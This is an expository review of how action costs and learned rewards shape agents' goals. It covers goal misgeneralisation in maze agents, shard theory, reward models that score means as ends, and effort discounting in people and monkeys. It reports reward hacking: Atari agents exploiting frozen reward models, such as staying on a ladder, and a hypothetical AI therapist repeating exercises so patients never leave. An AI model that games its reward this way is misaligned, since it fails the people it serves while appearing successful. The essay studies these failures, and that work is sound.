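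Regret is how much less reward an agent gets in a layout than the best policy would. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to pick the layouts where the agent's regret is highest. Here the adversary would pick from the 1% of layouts every time, and the agent's regret would be 2 instead of 0.02. To get its regret below 0.05, the agent would have to start going to B whenever B is close.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can pass training and still pursue a proxy goal that lowers its return. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that pursuing the proxy can lower the agent's return by more than C in a fraction α of training levels, and in a larger fraction β of the levels it meets later. Training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards and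 loses more than βC on average. It can pass because failing completely in a fraction α of levels lowers the average return by at most α.

They also prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels from the same space. In their main setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy has no regret on any level, and a policy within ε of that optimum has at most ε regret on each.

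The first theorem shows that standard training can leave a proxy in place, not that it usually will. The second assumes that designers can generate the rare levels and that the reward is correct in them. In the experiments on small grid worlds, standard training on a fixed mixture of levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy and sometimes misgeneralised too.

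Pursuing whichever goal is easier to reach is a proxy in this sense, since it usually leads the agent to the goal with higher net value but fails when action costs change. Minimax-regret training should remove this habit if the goal that is usually harder to reach is easy to reach in some of the possible levels. If B is far away in every level the designers can generate, the adversary cannot choose a level that exposes the habit.

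### Shard theory

Training on a better mixture of levels assumes that the agent will end up with one goal, and that the problem is to make it the right one. According to shard theory, which the alignment researcher Alexander Turner helped develop, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the kind of situation where the agent received it. The agent therefore ends up with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal. Each shard is active in situations like those that produced it, and the agent's behaviour results from all the active shards together.

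On this view, an agent would be drawn more strongly to a goal in situations like those in which it learned to reach it. If it learned to reach cheese only when the cheese was a few steps away, distant cheese would attract it weakly. A conventional agent with a fixed value for cheese and a discount factor would also go for distant cheese less often, so an experimenter can't distinguish the two kinds of agent by varying only the number of steps. Varying features that don't affect action costs can help, because the conventional agent should ignore them.

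### What predicted whether the mouse went to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the whole maze as input. During training, the agent earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

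The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 that had no cheese in the training region and had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which estimates how much each measurement raises or lowers the odds of that outcome. They tested eleven measurements one at a time, and six did better than always predicting cheese. The coefficients for three of those six kept the same sign when the researchers varied the data and the other measurements in the regression.

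| Measurement | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Together, the three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. All the coefficients are negative, so greater distance went with a lower chance of reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs.

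Only path distance measures an action cost. The mouse can't walk through walls, so the number of steps it must take depends on the path and not on how close the cheese looks. These agents had no step penalty, and discounting depends only on the number of steps. If the cheese is 20 steps from the decision square in two mazes, but just behind a wall in one of them, going to it has the same discounted value in both. An agent that goes more often when the cheese is just behind the wall is responding to something other than action cost. Mini and colleagues suggest that visual closeness itself activates the pursuit of cheese.

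The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker than the evidence for path distance. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Grietzer, writing as Peli on the Alignment Forum, reported that leaving out straight-line distance didn't reduce accuracy at all in a second batch of 10,000 runs, and he described his belief in the effect as weak. For a regression on all six measurements, the paper gives the coefficient for straight-line distance as +0.523, while the post gives −0.523. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because both report that the sign stayed the same throughout, and it is negative in the other regressions on these mazes.

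Mini and colleagues repeated the three-measurement regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for path distance was negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

The agent became far less likely to head for the cheese when mazes were edited by hand to lengthen the path to it while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This is better evidence than the regressions because the edits separate the effect of path length from that of the straight-line distances.

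Even so, the effect of path distance needn't come from the agent preferring closer goals. The policy chooses its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more opportunities to go wrong. If it made the right move 98% of the time and never recovered from an error, it would complete a path of 5 steps about 90% of the time and a path of 30 steps about 55% of the time. Peli acknowledges this problem with counting how often the agent gets the cheese. The team avoided it in the hand-edited mazes by looking at the probability of the first move towards the cheese.

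Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out. In training, the decision square was almost always inside the 5 × 5 region, a short walk from the cheese. A long path to the cheese requires more effort, but it is also unlike anything that training rewarded. The strongest predictor, the distance from the cheese to the corner, fits this explanation well. It mattered even when the regression accounted for the path from the decision square, and removing it reduced accuracy the most. The agent seems to have been most attracted to cheese near where it had found cheese in training, regardless of how far it had to walk.

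About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels whose activity follows the location of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a location of their choice by setting a single value in one channel to +5.5.

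Editing the channels worked less well for locations further from the route to the top-right corner. The edits show that the network stores the cheese's location in a form researchers can find and change, but how strongly a location attracts the agent still depends on its distance from that route. Placing real cheese at a location worked better than editing the channels, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

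### How far the maze results support shard theory

Peli prefers to describe the agent in terms of shards. A simple agent with a discount factor and fixed values for the cheese and the corner would respond only to the number of steps to each, so any real effect of straight-line distance is evidence against that simple model. He also suspects that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be odd if it had one stable goal. Statistics from the decision square can't settle whether they change, because they record only one position in each maze.

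A different fixed-goal account might still fit. Peli suggested one in which the agent gets some value on every turn for being near the corner and a constant value for being on the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't account for the game ending when it reaches the cheese. This would explain the effects of path distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner. He doubted that such a model would predict behavior in individual mazes well, but he hadn't tested it.

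A commenter on his post argued that the results depend on narrow training. With cheese in more varied places, or with a stronger learning algorithm, the agent would find the cheese, and describing it as a cheese-seeker would predict its behaviour better than describing it as a set of shards. A member of the team replied that the network was already large enough for its task and reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. Agents trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region still sometimes went to the corner. The commenter predicted that such an agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, which is compatible with occasional trips to the corner.

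The commenter also asked what shard theory predicts for an agent trained with cheese in two corners, when it fails to find cheese placed elsewhere. The team member's first guess was that it would go far to the right and end up either high or low, but he didn't know whether it would have one shard for going right or a separate one for each corner. If the theory fits either result, neither can count as much evidence for it. The same problem arises with action costs. Shard theory makes it plausible that goals gain more influence when they have low action costs and are reached often, but it doesn't specify how quickly that influence should fall as costs rise, or how long it should last once costs are equal.

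### Preferences that carry over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026) come closer to measuring standing valuations. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall, and placed the agent and its goal in random empty squares. The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent on each of the 8 red and black objects. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

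Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes for the tests. The resulting 24 objects make 276 pairs. An agent could run out of time without reaching either object in a pair, so they gave "no goal" its own score. Objects often scored lower than "no goal", meaning the agent was more likely to reach nothing than to reach that object.

The scores' 89.73% accuracy on held-back pairs comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It leaves out near-ties, where the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, and would probably be lower with them included. But the agents had never trained on choices between two rewarded objects, so training did not require them to have consistent preferences.

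The preferences reflected the agents' histories in several ways:

- Values for features of the first goal persisted whether or not the two goals had a feature in common.
- A feature that appeared in both goals became stronger than it would have been if it had appeared only in the second.
- The other feature of the second goal then gained much less value than it did without the earlier overlap. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross cared far less about crosses than one trained only on the red cross.
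- When the goals had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. When they didn't, order had no strong effect.

The toy calculation with diamonds and crosses shows the same pattern. Brown and Young tested the full model against the data, fitting its 57 parameters once for all 298 agents. Its prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing, 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training, and 0.153 for a version that used both stages but ignored their order. Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore helped a good deal in predicting its preferences, but knowing the order in which it learned them added little on average.

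Visual features also differed in how strongly agents learned to value them. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest influence. In the fitted model, the number that acts as a learning rate was 8.9 for crosses and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Differences of this size could easily hide an effect of action cost or be mistaken for one. If an experimenter gave crosses a low action cost and black rings a high one, an agent might later prefer crosses only because they are easier to learn about.

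Each agent had only one training run, and all used the same learning algorithm and type of network. The large number of goal combinations compensates for some of these limitations. Brown and Young say other algorithms still need testing, particularly those that learn a value for each action.

Their data include agents and objects at many different distances, but they didn't deliberately vary distance or analyse its effect in the paper or its appendices. They placed everything at random, so neither object in a test pair was closer on average, and the fitted scores compare objects that were roughly equally hard to reach. The training goals were also equally far away on average, so an agent had no reason to associate red, or crosses, with a longer walk. Langosco and colleagues changed where the goal was, and Mini and colleagues changed how far away it was in tests, but none of these researchers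 trained agents with one goal consistently harder to reach than another and then compared the two when they were equally hard to reach.

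## What happens when a learned reward confuses a goal's worth with the value of steps towards it?

Training can favour goals that take little effort to reach, even when the reward is correct. Separately, the reward itself can be wrong when the agent's designers learn it from human judgements.

For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so developers train a reward model, a network that estimates the reward from people's choices. In a common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model scores every step and adds up the scores within each clip. The predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is a logistic function of the difference between the two totals. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the choices, and the agent then learns to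 maximise the scores.

### How a means gets scored as an end

The totals cover only what happens inside the clips, but people also consider what will happen next. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot on a grid that earns 1 for reaching the top right corner and nothing elsewhere. If neither clip reaches the corner, both totals are zero, and the method assumes the person has no preference. A real person would probably pick the clip in which the robot gets closer. The reward model can match that choice only by giving higher scores to squares near the corner. Those squares have a high value because they lead to the goal, but reaching them earns no reward.

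Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward and value. They prove that in one case the learned reward consists of nothing but value. Suppose a person judges each clip by the reward it contains plus the value of the state it ends in, and each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out. The chance that the person prefers the move to state x over the move to state y is then

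σ(V(x) − V(y))

where σ is the logistic function and V is the value function. The reward model predicts σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the best fit makes these equal, so the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues define the mixture as

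c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The true reward is r, and β is the degree of conflation, with 0 < β ≤ 1. The constants c > 0 and k are included because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change which policy is best. The agents run forever without discounting, so the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step. To keep V finite, that average is subtracted from each step's reward before summing.

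### A small error with a large effect

Their main example has a common state, a means and an end.

| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the means, which works with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or move to the end |
| End | M | Return to the common state |

With M = 100 and ε = 1/98, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. The cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. This is the best policy. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

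To find the values, set the common state's value to 0. At the end, the agent collects 100, minus the average of 0.99, and returns to the common state:

V(end) = 100 − 0.99 + 0 = 99.01

At the means, it loses 1, minus the same average, and goes to the end:

V(means) = −1 − 0.99 + 99.01 = 97.02

The means has almost the same value as the end, although being there costs 1. Now suppose the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% value:

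r̂(common state) = 0

r̂(means) = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97.02 = 3.90

r̂(end) = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 99.01 = 99.95

A full cycle now yields a learned reward of 103.85 over 100 steps, or 1.04 per step, while staying at the means yields 3.90 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore goes to the means and never leaves, even though the learned reward is still about 25 times as high for the end as for the means. The agent's average true reward falls from 0.99 to −1.

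With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 2.05%. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it shrinks as the wait gets longer and the reward at the end gets larger. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal under the learned reward. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. For β = 5% this requires M above 3,600, but the calculation above shows that an M of 100 can be enough.

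If the learned reward is pure value, as in the single-move comparisons, M only has to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is 1.01 when ε is 1/98.

### Why the agent settles on the means

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task vulnerable. Some state gives a high reward but the agent can't visit it often, and another state has a high value and is easy to revisit but gives a reward well below the average.

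In this example, both the long wait and the option to stay at the means matter. If the agent could always leave the common state on the next step, a cycle would take 3 steps and earn 99, or 33 per step, and no degree of conflation would make staying at the means the better choice. If the wait were still 98 steps but the agent had to leave the means after one step, it could collect the mistaken reward of 3.90 only once per cycle, so it would complete the cycle as intended.

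The true cost of the means determines how much harm the error does. The next table varies only the cost of each step at the means, with β fixed at 5%, M at 100 and ε at 1/98.

| Cost per step at the means | Learned reward per step for staying | Learned reward per step for cycling | True average of the agent's choice | Best possible true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.80 | 1.05 | −0.1 | 1.00 |
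| 1 | 3.90 | 1.04 | −1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.02 | −3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A means with a low action cost traps the agent but does little damage per step. At a cost of 3, the agent is still trapped and each step does more damage. Above about 3.9, the cost outweighs the mistaken credit and the agent moves on to the goal. The most harmful means is therefore one whose cost is just below that threshold.

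This agent's error is in the reward it maximises, and the action cost affects only its choice. An observer might conclude that the agent has come to value the end less because the end is so slow to reach, but its ratings of 3.90 and 99.95 don't depend on how often it has made the trip. If somebody cut the average wait from 98 steps to 20 and left the learned rewards alone, a cycle would earn 103.85 in 22 steps, or 4.72 per step, and an agent that knew about the change would go for the end.

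The trap also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, and here a more far-sighted agent does worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the means is worth 390 in learned reward and moving on is worth about 203, so the agent stays. With a factor of 0.95, staying is worth 78 and moving on about 116, so the agent moves on because the large reward is only one step away.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye

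The cases Marklund and colleagues cite come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In that paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using demonstrations and a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The new agents' learned reward rose while their game score collapsed.

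In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key it needs to complete the level. The new agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that it could remain on the ladder indefinitely, whereas completing the level ends the game and any chance of further reward. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they add that a video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder. This suggests that the reward conflates a goal's worth with the value of steps towards it.

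In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues consider this a similar case. But the agent sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, and they think the reward model was also rewarding these near misses. They treat that as a separate fault. A model could make that mistake simply because a near miss looks like a catch, even if nobody gave credit for what a state leads to.

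Neither game is good evidence that human foresight causes the problem. The frozen reward models appear to come from runs in which a program, not a person, labelled the clips. The program compared only the points scored within each clip, so its labels didn't reflect what might happen next. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. Their reward models generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. Van Roy's notes describe the ladder case as the result of human choices and credit it to Christiano's team, but his paper with Marklund and Infanger credits Ibarz and colleagues. The ladder case does show what an agent may do once a means carries reward, whatever the source of that reward.

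Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labellers are more relevant to the cause. The labellers were contractors told to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to let the ball past and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Human labels beat the program's labels in one game, Beamrider, probably because the extra guidance helped there.

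### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers also add rewards for progress by hand, because an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to wait until the end of a task for a reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent steering a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its goal. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because it earned a reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

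Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, closes this loophole. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to every step's reward

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so the agent can't profit by going round. The three-state example shows the difference from conflation if each state's potential is its value.

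| Move | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state to means | 0 | +97.02 | 97.02 |
| Means to means | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Means to end | −1 | +1.99 | 0.99 |
| End to common state | 100 | −99.01 | 0.99 |

A full cycle still earns 99, and staying at the means still loses 1 per step. The agent gets a large reward for arriving at the means but has to arrive again to get another, whereas with a conflated reward it gets rewarded for being there.

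Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies for the original reward unchanged, but it doesn't make that reward correct. If the learned reward gives 3.90 per step at the means, no choice of potential removes the trap, because staying in place doesn't change the potential. The guarantee also doesn't cover which policy an agent will have reached when training stops.

Another possibility is that reward models learn something closer to a shaped reward than to pure value. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people judge clips by how good the decisions in them are. A reward model would then learn the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the three-state example, the advantage of staying at the means is −1.99. Knox and colleagues prove that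 using the exact advantage as the reward leaves an agent's best policies unchanged.

When two clips show single moves from the same state and each move's result is certain, this account predicts the same choices as Marklund and colleagues' account. The two accounts differ in the reward model. A model that scores only states has to assign the credit for progress to the state, while one that scores actions can assign it to the move. The Atari reward models received only the screen as input, not the agent's actions.

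Scoring actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because we can learn only how much better one action is than another from comparing them within a state, not whether the best one should score 0 or 0.1. If an error gives a loop of actions a positive total score, an undiscounted agent can go round it forever. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, comparing an agent that maximised the total learned score with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent did better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task required the agent to finish.

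Knox and colleagues note that developers of ChatGPT and similar models treated each reply as a complete task, even in a long conversation. The learned score of one reply doesn't add to the scores of later ones, so the model can't gain by repeating the same steps towards a goal. That protection would disappear if developers trained a model to maximise its total learned score over many turns.

### Learning reward and value separately

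Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing what the reward model assumes about people. Their model scores a clip by

sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state)

and learns the reward and the value function from the same choices. A person's expectations about the future then have somewhere to go other than the reward. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the left edge of a grid brings it back on the right, near the treasure. The person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and interprets the choice as a correct judgement of the robot's decision, will infer a large reward on the left. The new model can record the mistake as a high value for the left edge and leave the reward correct.

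Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and a value function together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, the reward function ranks whole futures correctly. The proof assumes that a reward function can express what the person wants, and that the person compares clips by imagining the future that follows each one, using a consistent picture of how the world works and what the agent will do. That picture can be wrong, but the agent's long-run average in it must not depend on where the agent starts.

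It also matters which clips are compared. If two clips each show a single move from the same state, the reward cancels and the comparison reveals only a difference in value. Comparing two routes to the same final state is more useful. In the three-state example, one clip could go straight from the means to the end, while another stays at the means for an extra step first. Both clips end with the same value, so the person's choice depends on the action cost of the extra step. Marklund and Van Roy report that their method recovered the reward efficiently in simulations, even when the simulated person had false beliefs. Later, with Infanger, they warned that perfect separation may be too difficult, and the three-state example suggests that even a small remaining error can matter.

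Another remedy is to keep collecting human feedback during training. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, the labeller could rate a fruitless behaviour poorly once it became common, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. This depends on somebody recognising the behaviour as fruitless. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model gives credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Such short exercises are a normal early step in treatment, but the therapist could keep repeating them because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. A provider who noticed could correct that reward, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

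## What do costs do to valuation in people and animals?

Psychologists mostly find that a reward's subjective value falls as the effort needed to obtain it rises, which they call effort discounting. But effort that a person or animal has already spent sometimes makes the reward seem better. Psychologists have to infer from people's choices how costly they find an action such as climbing a flight of stairs, whereas the designer of an artificial agent can set the cost of a step.

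### How effort lowers the value of a reward

In a typical experiment, people choose between a small reward that takes no effort and a larger one that they get for squeezing a hand grip. The experimenter varies one of the rewards until they choose both options equally often, then does the same at other levels of force. The resulting indifference points trace out a curve. Cuevas Rivera, Strobel and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, list the formulas that researchers have proposed for it. For a reward r, an effort E and a constant k that is larger for people who dislike effort more, the main ones are:

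- linear: r − kE
- hyperbolic: r / (1 + kE)
- parabolic: r − kE²
- sigmoidal: r multiplied by a factor that falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again

In the next table, I have tuned each formula so that a reward of 10 is worth 2 at full effort.

| Effort, as a share of the maximum | Linear | Hyperbolic | Parabolic | Sigmoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
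| 50% | 6 | 3.3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The parabolic formula has the same form as the squared-force penalty that designers use for simulated robots. With k at 8, raising the effort from 10% to 20% of the maximum lowers the value by 0.24, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 1.36. Suppose goal A gives 10 for an effort of 25%, and goal B gives 12 for an effort of 75%. A is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and B is worth 12 − 4.5 = 7.5, so the person chooses A. If B also took an effort of 25%, it would be worth 11.5, and the person would choose it instead. The two goals are worth the same when B takes an effort of about 56%.

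*Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues, 2015) reports that effort and delay reduced the value of rewards in different ways. In the study, 23 people chose between rewards that required 12-second grips of different strengths, and on another day between rewards that came after delays of up to 75 weeks. A sigmoidal formula correctly predicted 84% of the effort choices, and a hyperbolic formula 77%. Both predicted 71% of the delay choices, but a formal comparison favoured the hyperbolic formula. Extra force mattered most when the grip was already hard, whereas an extra week mattered most when the wait was short. People who were more averse to effort were not more averse to waiting, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

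In a second experiment, with 14 people, Klein-Flügge and colleagues measured the indifference points without assuming a formula. For ten of them, value fell slowly at first and then faster.

Other comparisons are less clear. *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski, 2017) describes an earlier study by Hartmann and colleagues, in which the parabolic formula fitted 18 of 24 people best. Białaszek and colleagues asked 114 people to make hypothetical choices about squeezing a grip or adding up four-digit numbers between 30 and 150 times. The best formula overall was r − kEˢ, where s is fitted to the data. They conclude that each extra unit of effort reduces the reward's value by more than the last, which corresponds to an s above 1. The curves they fitted to the group's median choices support this. But when they fitted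 each person separately, the median s was above 1 only for the largest reward. It was between 0.74 and 0.85 for the two smaller ones, so for many people the first units of effort reduced the reward's value the most.

Their data also suggest that the same effort takes a larger amount but a smaller share off a larger reward, whereas a step penalty subtracts a fixed amount and a discount factor removes a fixed share. Under the parabolic curves fitted to the median choices, doing 150 sums took about 58% (46 złoty) off a reward of 80 Polish złoty, 37% (149 złoty) off 400 and 17% (514 złoty) off 3,000.

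### Choosing effort because it gets something done

People sometimes choose the harder option even when it pays less. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* (Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight turns to reach a goal. On each turn, a harder squeeze brought more progress but fewer coins than an easier one, and participants kept their coins only if they reached the goal. They chose the harder squeeze more often under greater deadline pressure, which the researchers define as the work remaining divided by the time remaining. In an ordinary effort task with no goal to reach, the same people avoided effort.

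Pisauro and colleagues conclude that pressure turns effort from a cost into something people seek. But their results also fit a planner for whom effort remains just as costly. If only a hard squeeze will reach the goal in time, that planner could choose it despite the effort, because an easy squeeze would lose all the coins.

Cuevas Rivera and colleagues gave 55 people a similar problem with mental effort. To win 20 cents, they needed five points in ten turns. Each turn, they could sort long numbers for an almost certain point or single digits for a 50% chance of one. Some worked hard early, and others put off the effort in case luck made it unnecessary. A model in which each person planned ahead with fixed discounting rates could explain both patterns without any change in how burdensome the person found the effort.

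### Does effort change what people learn?

*Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effort affects only choices or also what people learn about rewards. The researchers gave 23 healthy adults a dose of sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of receptor for dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation and learning. Another 19 took a placebo. The study was double-blind, so neither participants nor experimenters knew who had taken which.

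Each participant then made 300 choices between two abstract pictures. Choosing one took a squeeze of more than 5% of the person's maximum force, and choosing the other took more than 44%. Participants knew these force requirements from the start, and the requirements never changed. They had to learn how often each picture led to a reward. At any time this rate was either 70% or 30%, and it could change without warning after 12 or 24 choices.

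The researchers modelled the learned reward value V of each picture separately from its action value V′:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V′ = V − k × E

Here r is 1 if the picture pays off and 0 if it doesn't, α is the learning rate, and E is 0.05 for the easy picture and 0.44 for the hard one. The chance of choosing a picture is a logistic function of the difference between the two pictures' action values. With the placebo group's average k of 0.24, the extra effort lowers the hard picture's action value by about 0.09. A participant who expected the hard picture to pay off about 9 percentage points more often than the easy one would therefore be equally likely to choose either.

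They compared three models that differ only in the learning rate:

- In the first, people learn equally fast from wins and losses.
- In the second, people can learn at different rates from wins and losses, whatever the effort.
- In the third, the gap between those two rates depends on how hard the person has just squeezed.

The third model fitted the placebo group best. Harder squeezes made people learn more from wins and less from losses. With parameters close to the group's averages, increasing a squeeze from 10% to 50% of maximum force raises the learning rate after a win from 0.89 to 0.92 and lowers the rate after a loss from 0.87 to 0.82. The researchers also shuffled each person's record of effort across trials 1,000 times, and the fit got worse every time.

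In the sulpiride group, the second model fitted best. People still learned more from wins than from losses, but effort no longer affected that difference. The drug did not measurably change their strength or how often they chose the hard picture, and they still found effort costly. They picked the better picture about 4 percentage points less often than the placebo group and were about 5 points less likely to repeat a choice that had just won.

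On this account, effort lowers a picture's action value when the person chooses but raises the reward value the person learns. If both pictures pay off half the time, the learning rates above give average learned values of about 0.51 for the easy picture and 0.53 for the hard one. This difference offsets roughly a quarter of the effort cost. The drug seems to remove the effect on learning but not the effect on choice.

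The evidence for this depends heavily on the models. In the raw choices, the drug did not significantly change how effort affected people's tendency to repeat wins or to switch after losses. The researchers had planned to give everyone both the drug and the placebo, a week apart, but they analysed only the first session because people's strategies changed after it.

All three models assume that V contains no cost. The effort each picture required stayed the same throughout, so someone who had absorbed part of the cost into V would have made almost the same choices as someone who subtracted it each time. To distinguish these two possibilities, the experimenters would have had to make both pictures equally easy and see which one people preferred.

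Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the effect on learning helps people who dislike effort. On placebo, participants with a stronger dislike of effort (a higher k) also had learning rates that depended more on effort. In simulations, agents with a strong dislike of effort were about 4 percentage points less accurate than others, unless their learning rates also depended strongly on effort. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind in the real participants' accuracy.

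### Costs that depend on past effort or on the reward

An agent's experience can also change how costly effort seems. In *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) trained two macaques to earn juice by moving a joystick against a brake. The resistance varied from almost nothing to about 10 newtons, and the juice always came one second after the choice. In many rodent experiments, the harder option also takes longer, so the animal may be avoiding the delay rather than the effort.

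The researchers estimated the value of juice from choices that differed only in juice, and the cost of effort from choices that differed only in effort. They then used these estimates to predict choices in which both differed. Subtracting the cost from the value predicted these choices better than hyperbolic or exponential discounting did.

The researchers expected the monkeys to tire during a session and become more averse to effort, but the monkeys became less averse. The researchers' best explanation was that the monkeys judged effort against a reference point, the effort they had learned to expect from earlier trials. Each newton above the reference point counted about three times as much as each newton below it.

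Suppose each newton of force adds 0.1 to an option's cost up to the force a monkey expects (its reference point) and 0.3 beyond it. If the monkey expects 2 newtons, the cost of an 8-newton option is 2 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.0 higher than that of an effortless one. If it expects 6 newtons, the difference is only 6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. The monkey's past effort has made the hard option more acceptable without changing the value of the juice. If both options took the same effort, the reference point would not affect the choice.

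With only two monkeys, other explanations are possible. If a monkey's choices became more random during a session, it would seem less sensitive to both effort and juice, and sensitivity to both did fall. The link with recent effort could also be partly reverse causation, because a monkey that happens to mind effort less will have chosen more of it on recent trials.

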